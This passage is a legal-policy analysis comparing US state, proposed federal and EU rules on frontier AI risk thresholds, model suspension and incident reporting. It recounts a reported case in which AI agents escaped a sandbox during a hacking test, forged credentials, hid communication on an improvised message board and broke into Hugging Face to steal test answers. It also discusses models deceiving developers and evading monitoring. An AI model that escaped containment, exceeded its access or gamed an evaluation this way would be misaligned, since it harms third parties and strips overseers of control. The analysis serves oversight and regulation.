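The two federal texts, unlike the state laws, set a limit on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. They use nearly the same words to define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

The obvious way to apply this is to compare two expected values:

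probability of benefits × size of benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model will almost certainly bring its users $30 billion of benefits a year, but each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that it helps someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use, the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The benefits are thirty times the expected loss, so the model passes a cost-benefit test. It would keep passing until the chance of the epidemic reached 3% a year, which most people would not call acceptable.

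Defenders of the test can argue that regulators approve medicines on much the same principle, and that a rule against all catastrophic risk would forbid every capable model. The test also goes further than the states have. But the patients who take a risky medicine are usually the ones it might cure, while an epidemic started with a model's help could kill people who never used the model.

The statutory definition also skews the comparison toward benefits. The comparison includes all of a model's benefits, however small and scattered, but only the risks that the bill defines as catastrophic. If a model saves two million people $1,000 each, the $2 billion counts as a benefit, but if it also helps to defraud two million people of $1,000 each in separate incidents, the loss is not counted. An attack that could never harm more than 40 people is not counted either.

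The test also compares total benefits with total expected harm, so a model can pass even if the company leaves out a safeguard it ought to add. For example, another safeguard might cost $10 million and remove half of the $1 billion expected loss, but the model would be acceptable without it. It is also unclear from the definition whether to subtract benefits that people could get from a safer model already on the market, as Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm expected without AI. Federal regulations might settle these points, since the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments.

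Under the FRONTIER Act, only very large developers would face this test. Each would hire an independent verification organisation, which is a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the assessor would have seven more days to judge whether that is adequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or not responding, but none for failing the test. Regulations could make some corrective action compulsory, but the bill does not include the ban that New York dropped.

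### Suspending a model

The FRONTIER Act includes a power to stop a model, which no state law does. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor who finds that a model fails the benefits test in a way that poses such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

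The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is already a chance of future harm, so read literally, a *present* catastrophic risk is any such chance that exists today. Every model with a foreseeable and material risk of killing more than 50 people would then qualify, including models that comfortably pass the benefits test. The drafters more likely meant that the catastrophe itself must be close. The duty on assessors supports that reading, because it treats imminence as an addition to failing the test. But a Secretary who wanted broad power could cite the literal wording.

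Either way, nobody has to be hurt first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have used the Hugging Face hack as evidence of what OpenAI's agents might do next, even though the hack fell below California's reporting threshold.

The procedure lets the Secretary suspend a model quickly. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The order requires only a preliminary determination, and the Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, at which the government must show adequate evidence. If the developer waits until the last day, the Secretary's decision is due by April 10, and the provisional order expires on April 15 at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order by then. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

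Until there is a final order, courts could review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. A company could lose six weeks of business to a mistaken suspension without a court ever reviewing it on other grounds, although the Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

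The bill also limits the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this process would be the only way for any federal official, expressly including the President, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If the White House wanted a model withdrawn because of an imminent catastrophe, it would have to go through the Secretary's process, with its written findings and deadlines.

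### When crossing the line brings protection

The FRONTIER Act also uses the same definition to limit liability. A licensed assessor would be immune from lawsuits over losses that result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

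If a licensed assessor had carelessly missed the model's chemical weapons capability, the 66 victims of the attack on the railway station could not sue the assessor for negligence. The railway could not sue over the $450 million of damage even if the assessor's misconduct was deliberate, because the exception covers only death and physical injury. If the station had been half empty and the gas had harmed 33 people, the harm would be below both thresholds, so the immunity might not apply and the assessor could face claims from everyone affected.

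So the assessor is better protected from lawsuits when the disaster is worse. The parties' usual arguments are also reversed, since the assessor's lawyers would want to count as many serious injuries as possible and the victims' lawyers would want to keep the count at 50 or below. The assessor could also argue that what materialised in the half-empty station was still a *risk* to more than 50 people, and the wording gives that argument some support. Raising the threshold would let more victims sue, because fewer disasters would qualify for immunity. In a law that imposes duties, such as SB 53, a higher threshold instead exempts more companies.

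The argument for the immunity is that few firms would take the work without it. An assessor might earn a few million dollars from a developer and then face claims in the billions, and insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks. The argument against it is that it removes the fear of being sued over the disasters that assessors are there to prevent. The bill relies on licensing instead of lawsuits. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified later fails the benefits test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't carry out. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems, but revoking a licence doesn't compensate people who have already been hurt.

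The bill gives developers no such immunity. Extending it to them would change much more, because the developer is usually the defendant with money, and the prospect of paying for a catastrophe is one of its reasons to prevent one. Supporters could argue that developers should not face ruin for what criminals do with a general-purpose product, particularly if protection depended on meeting safety conditions. Whether that exchange was fair would depend almost entirely on the conditions. If publishing a framework were enough, a document that a company already has to write would protect it from its worst possible liabilities.

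### What would happen to the state laws

Both federal texts would preempt, or override, state law. The June draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reports a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws.

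The FRONTIER Act's version has no end date but is narrower. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing of that risk, or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law deal mostly with those three areas. Whether they would survive depends largely on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. Duties that California already imposes could stay if "new" means new since the federal act, but not if it means additional to the federal duties. The second reading fits better with the sponsors' stated aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules, and with the bill's ban on *enforcing* state requirements as well as adopting them.

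The list of areas oddly omits bans on deployment and emergency shutdowns. On the wording alone, Congress could override New York's disclosure rules and leave the state free to bring back the ban it dropped. Newsom's advisers have proposed both independent testing and a state power to shut models down. The clause would block the testing more clearly than the shutdown power. A developer would certainly argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal one, and it might win.

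None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

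## How does European law draw the line without counting deaths or dollars?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", without setting a threshold of deaths or damage. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning in EU law than it does among insurers.

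### What makes a risk systemic

The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page require a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

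High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the line moves as the best models improve. If only one model in the world can coach a novice through making nerve gas, the risk is clearly specific to high-impact capabilities. If 30 models can do it two years later, and the leading ones can do much more, a company releasing another model with the same ability could argue that the risk is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, even though the gas is just as deadly. California's threshold of 50 people is fixed. The advantage of a moving line is that legislators don't have to predict what the most dangerous models will be able to do.

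The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) measures a catastrophe by its effect on a market, probably because the EU has broad powers over trade between its members and weaker ones over security. Its first article lists improving the internal market among its purposes. In practice the market test may exclude little, since a model on sale across Europe could help an attacker there.

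The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but sets no minimum for either. In the case of the railway station attack, a lawyer would therefore ask whether coaching novices in chemical weapons is a frontier capability and whether the danger could spread at scale, without needing to count the 66 victims. The attack is confined to one station, but every user of the model could ask for the same coaching, so the risk probably meets the second condition.

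### The presumption at 10^25 operations

A company would struggle to tell from this definition alone whether the extra duties apply to it. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That is a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but would not count as a frontier model in California.

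Under Article 52, a company can rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With that notice, it can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company whose expensive training run went badly might submit test results showing that its model is far less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as one with systemic risk.

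The Commission can also designate a model that took less computation to train, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. California has no similar way to cover a dangerous model below its compute threshold.

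Some of the strongest criticism of the 10^25 figure comes from the experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of that guidance, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They want the Commission to update the threshold and create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament, but it was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, 2026.

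### The risks a company must look for

The guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Main difference from California's list |
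|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain | Covers accidents, and help need not be expert-level |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Does not depend on a model evading someone's control |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Covers attacks that a person directs |
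| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers | No equivalent |

A cyberattack may fall outside California's definition if a human supervises it, but the Code's test is whether the model enables such attacks, whoever directs them.

Harm from manipulation is harder to quantify. A political party could use a model to hold private conversations with five million voters and tell each one the lie most likely to work. Nobody would die or lose property, so neither of California's thresholds would apply. A legislature could try to assign a dollar value to a corrupted election, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate it.

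Companies must also look for risks beyond these four. They begin with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment and to "non-human welfare", threats to democratic processes, and concentration of power. Companies list the risks, consider the nature and possible sources of each, and decide which are systemic. Possible sources include a model's abilities, its tendencies (such as unreliability or deception) and the tools it can use.

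This list looks far broader than anything in the US laws, but a company can remove a lot from it because each additional risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Much older and weaker models can produce fake sexual images of real people, so a company could reasonably conclude that its new model's ability to do so is not a systemic risk, however many people it hurts. It might reach the same conclusion about a chatbot that worsens users' depression, though other laws may cover both harms. The Code's coverage of rights and democracy is therefore most secure where it overlaps with manipulation, which a company can't remove.

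The Code's lack of a single-incident rule makes a clearer difference. If a model defrauds two million people of $1,000 each, the frauds could together count as harmful manipulation or as a risk to economic security. The chemical plant malfunction, where a model misreads a sensor and releases toxic gas, also has a better chance of counting than under California's law, because the Code includes chemical accidents. A company might object that misreading a sensor is a failure of the model's capabilities rather than a result of them.

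### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

*GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, explains that companies should assess risks for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. After identifying a risk, the company develops scenarios of how it might occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate". A company could use California's threshold of 50 people to measure severity, but the Code doesn't require it.

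The company must then set its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also add other measures. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

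Suppose a company's tier for chemical weapons begins where half the novices in a supervised trial can, with the model's help, complete the steps for making a known nerve agent, using harmless substitutes. If 42% succeed, the result is below the line, but the Code requires a safety margin for problems such as weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people learn to get around. If the company's earlier trials understated its models' abilities by about ten percentage points, it would be hard to justify treating this model as below the line.

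A company may still be able to release a model that crosses a line. An older METR template for company frameworks defines an "unacceptable" tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable *without* adequate safeguards. Its example for cyber offence is a model that can carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication by itself. A company with such a model could therefore add filters or limit access, assess the model again and release it.

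If the risk remains unacceptable, a signatory must not proceed and must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary until it has dealt with the problem. This resembles the ban on unreasonably risky deployment that New York dropped, but it also covers developing a model and using it internally. Under the Code, the company makes the first judgment about whether the risk is acceptable, whereas a court would have judged what was unreasonable under New York's ban. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models, supervises the company's judgment.

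A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming the framework, and a report on each model before release. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. California, by contrast, does not require a company to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

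### Would a number be better?

AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of harm clarifies the debate and forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. It suggests that tiers could reflect expected harm, each with specific precautions. Under the Code, two companies could test equally dangerous models, choose different criteria, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them, and an outsider could find both justifications plausible.

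The research centre CSET also notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk, but it sees some value in making them set the criteria in advance, because they then can't simply change them when a release is approaching. This protection is limited because a company can still revise its framework, although it must record how and why, and the AI Office will see the change.

California's numerical threshold fixes how severe the harm must be, but the company still judges whether the risk is "material". Under the EU's approach, the company assesses both severity and probability, then must decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable. A numerical threshold is better for telling a company when to send a report, but the EU's approach is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, provided that someone competent checks the company's reasoning.

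That last condition is the main weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The drafting chairs defend their chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world, but they too called for many more staff, including 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026.

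Meta, by contrast, refused to sign because it thinks the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Broad terms such as "society as a whole" make it hard for a company to know in advance whether the AI Office will accept its analysis. Meta still faces this uncertainty without signing, because the Act still applies and Meta has to show compliance by other means.

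### Signatures, enforcement and the simplification package

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list. In July, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

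Companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

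The European Union's simplification package, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left this system largely unchanged. It delayed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, it also banned AI systems that generate explicit content of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The official text shows no amendment to the 10^25 presumption, and a September copy in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* has the same definition of systemic risk.

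The Hugging Face hack came days before the new powers took effect. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the hack was reportable under the Act, but California found that it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

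On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk describes these as requests for information, and no published decision seems to have tested the definition of systemic risk or rejected a company's criteria for accepting that risk.

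## Which AI incidents must be reported, and does anyone have to be hurt first?

Developers usually know that their models have caused trouble before regulators do, so governments depend on developers to tell them. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", which in most cases means that someone has already died or been injured. The federal FRONTIER Act would use the same term but require injury less often. The EU uses the term "serious incident", which covers a different list of harms.

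### Four events in American law

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, must be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury", though one injured person is enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a thief copies the weights in March and uses the model in November to attack a hospital, injuring a patient, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until November. By then the thief may have passed copies to other people.

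**Loss of control** also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped from its developer and wiped a company's records without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it under this heading.

**A catastrophe that has happened** means harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion normally apply.

**Deception of the developer** counts as an incident when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only event on the list that requires no harm. Deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count. Developers often test whether models will cheat and lie by tempting them to, and without the exemption they might have to report every test in which a model did.

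SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only when an event already qualifies as a critical safety incident and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If an agent escapes and gets into the controls of a hospital's oxygen supply, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it until a patient is harmed, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that meets the law's fourth definition of such an incident. A sensible company would report it at once, and other laws might require it to.

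SB 53's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft of model weights that causes property damage. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't extend the company's duty to report. The legislature may have intended the difference, or it may have changed one definition and forgotten to change the other.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, copies California's four events. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted SB 315, also requires death or bodily injury before theft of model weights or loss of control must be reported. Summaries can be misleading on this point. Capitol News Illinois reported that developers must report "any incidents that could cause harm", which is much broader than the actual requirement. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* lists loss of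 control as reportable without mentioning injury.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deletes the words about death and injury from its provisions on both weight theft and loss of control, so the theft in the example would have to be reported in March. The bill keeps the exemption for tests, but again only for deception, so a model that escaped during a test could still have to be reported as a loss of control.

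### When the clock starts and who reads the report

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period begins when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by delaying its conclusion. In California, a company could try to argue that it had not discovered the incident until its investigators finished their work.

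McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that Illinois also has a 72-hour reporting deadline and a reasonable-belief standard. Reports there go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

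The public sees very little of these incident reports. California and New York exempt them from their public records laws, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Illinois amended its freedom of information law to exempt specified material. The states will instead produce yearly reports, and California's might give the number of incidents without naming the companies involved.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | European Union |
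|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | No injury needed | No injury needed, under the Code of Practice |
| Loss of control | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | No injury needed | Only if it leads to a listed harm or a serious security breach |
| Realised catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable if it leads to a listed harm |
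| Deception of the developer | No injury needed | No injury needed | No injury needed | No injury needed | Not listed separately |
| Exemption for tests | Deception only | Deception only | Deception only | Deception only | None |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
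| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency agency | Commerce Department | AI Office |
| Individual reports public? | No | No | Largely exempt | No | No |

In each of the US texts, the 24-hour notice goes to a suitable authority such as the police. The New York and Illinois duties begin on January 1, 2027.

A report can also be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Morrison Foerster lists the same items for Illinois.

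### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, but its threshold is much lower than California's 50 people. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one person's death or serious harm to their health. Serious harm to property or the environment also counts, as does serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights count too, which could include a leak of personal data.

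A company whose model poses systemic risk, as the EU defines it, must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The five-day deadline applies even if nobody is injured, and the breaches it covers include cyberattacks, theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside system.

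The Code also requires more than the American laws do. A signatory must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped, reasoned that the platform Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and broke in to look for them.

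OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on August 26, shows that the trouble began much earlier:

- **Late May.** An agent in a training run gained internet access that OpenAI had not given it. An internal team noticed disallowed access of this kind, and saw an agent using an improvised message board.
- **July 4 to 8.** Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service. The security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. Agents regained internet access on July 8.
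- **July 10 to 13.** Agents obtained exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into the company's systems.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, disclosed it publicly. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.
- **July 19 and 20.** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own network, and a day later its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face.
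- **July 21.** OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported any injuries, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

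*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own. By contrast, people directed an earlier espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

### Was a report due in California?

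KQED reports that SB 53 did not require the hack to be reported, because the law covers only incidents that "kill or injure someone or that cause catastrophic harm" and "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Covino and colleagues also think the incident "likely falls below" the thresholds of all three state laws. California concluded that the hack did not meet its reporting threshold.

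That conclusion may well be right, but KQED's explanation doesn't match the text of the law. Three of the four events are fairly easy to rule out. OpenAI does not report that anyone took its models' weights, and a theft would have needed an injury anyway. The company had plainly lost control of its agents, but there was no reported injury. A catastrophic risk does not seem to have "materialized" either, because the damage was small and the more natural reading is that a risk of a billion-dollar loss materializes when the loss happens. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the same attack might have gone on to cause losses that large.

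Deception is harder to rule out. It is the only reportable event that requires no harm, though KQED's summary of the law omits it. It is also the only one with an exemption for tests, and that exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceptive techniques against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to find out whether models could exploit weaknesses in software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. Some of the earlier misconduct happened in training runs, which weren't evaluations.

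The argument for a report is that, in July, agents used forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's network and left messages for one another in places where OpenAI had not allowed communication. Forging credentials is deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word, and it helped the agents get past the company's controls. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that its models can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", so it would have some difficulty denying that the incident showed an increased risk.

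OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that breaking through a control isn't the same as deceiving the person who set it, and that most of what the company describes is breaking through. If every false credential counted as deception, almost any intrusion into a developer's own systems would satisfy that part of the definition. The increase must also be in *catastrophic* risk, and stealing the answers to a test is very different from killing 50 people. The counterargument is that the same skills would work just as well against a bank or a power company.

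Neither reading is clearly wrong. Without a court ruling, a cautious company would have filed a report, since the form is short, the state keeps reports confidential and the penalty for wrongly failing to file can reach $1 million. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 20, it had until August 4 to file. Its public statement on July 21 would not have been enough, because the law requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

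Hugging Face could have filed a report too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

### The same facts under the other laws

If New York's law had been in force, the same arguments would have applied, but the reporting deadline would have been July 23. In Illinois, too, the incident would not have counted as weight theft or loss of control, because no one was injured.

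The FRONTIER Act would have produced a clearer answer. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase surely covers agents that escape a sandbox and attack another company. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. An internal team had already seen disallowed internet access in late May. If that was enough for a reasonable belief that OpenAI had lost control of a model, the 72 hours would have started then, and the report would have been due by early June, more than five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

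OpenAI could answer that one agent reaching the internet is a bug that nobody would naturally call a loss of control. It could also say that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The bill's test is what the "developer" has learned, but it does not specify whether one team's knowledge is enough.

In Europe, the incident fits the Code's five-day category well because it was a cyberattack and a serious security breach. OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25. Herbosch concluded that the hack was reportable under the Act. Agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, took part in the attack. This weakens the possible objection that the Act doesn't apply because it is mainly about models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release the research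 model that did most of the damage.

### Should near misses count?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The state laws don't require reports of most near misses, which fits poorly with the California Legislature's reasons for requiring reports at all. Its findings describe a need to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and to let the government respond when models develop threatening abilities. The Hugging Face incident provided that kind of information, but it was disclosed in a voluntary blog post, and the state had no clear right to learn of it any other way.

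Without a duty to report, public knowledge of an incident depends on what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report in the weeks after its first statement. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from the rest of the industry and reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The full report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure, on August 26.

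That voluntary report was far more informative than anything a state would have required. It also corrected OpenAI's early account. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted OpenAI as blaming GPT‑5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", while the August version attributes most of the activity to an internal research model of about Sol's size. OpenAI disclosed its role after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and it might have been slower if nobody outside the company had noticed.

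KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or may not have disclosed them. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask the whole industry how often an internally used model acted outside its authorised boundary in the past year, and how many of those events each company disclosed. Their examples include a model getting out of a sandbox, obtaining credentials it was not given and disabling monitoring.

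The main objection to a duty this broad is that it would produce too many reports. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 crosses some boundary, it would have to file 100 reports a day, nearly all of them trivial. An office with a few analysts would soon stop reading them and could miss a serious one. An injury requirement avoids this and is much easier to apply than a phrase like "loss of control".

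A law could reduce the number of reports without waiting for an injury by covering only agents that reach the open internet or another organisation's systems, or by letting companies report a pattern once. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and that those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on their message board during the incident. One report that agents kept trying apparently impossible tasks would have been more useful than thousands about individual agents.

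A second objection is that reporting duties can penalize companies for monitoring their systems. Suppose one developer monitors all its agents closely and reports 40 escapes, while another monitors almost nothing and reports none. The second company looks safer and has less paperwork. In every US text the duty depends on what the developer discovers or has reason to believe, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by knowing less. This is less of a problem when the rule requires an injury, because victims tend to complain whether or not the company was monitoring.

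Confidentiality helps here, and all the American texts offer some. Illinois's audits may also help, since an auditor assessing a company's internal controls could notice that it barely monitors its agents. But none of the laws requires a minimum level of monitoring, and without one, a near-miss rule would burden the most careful companies most.

Aviation has dealt with both problems for decades. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. The list is specific, so operators don't have to debate what counts as a near miss. For less serious mistakes, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI regulators could write a similar list fairly easily, but anonymity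 would be harder to provide. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so a reader could often guess which company an anonymised report described.

Under the EU's Code, the AI Office may learn of near misses, but only after a serious incident. When a signatory reports such an incident, it must include related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses.

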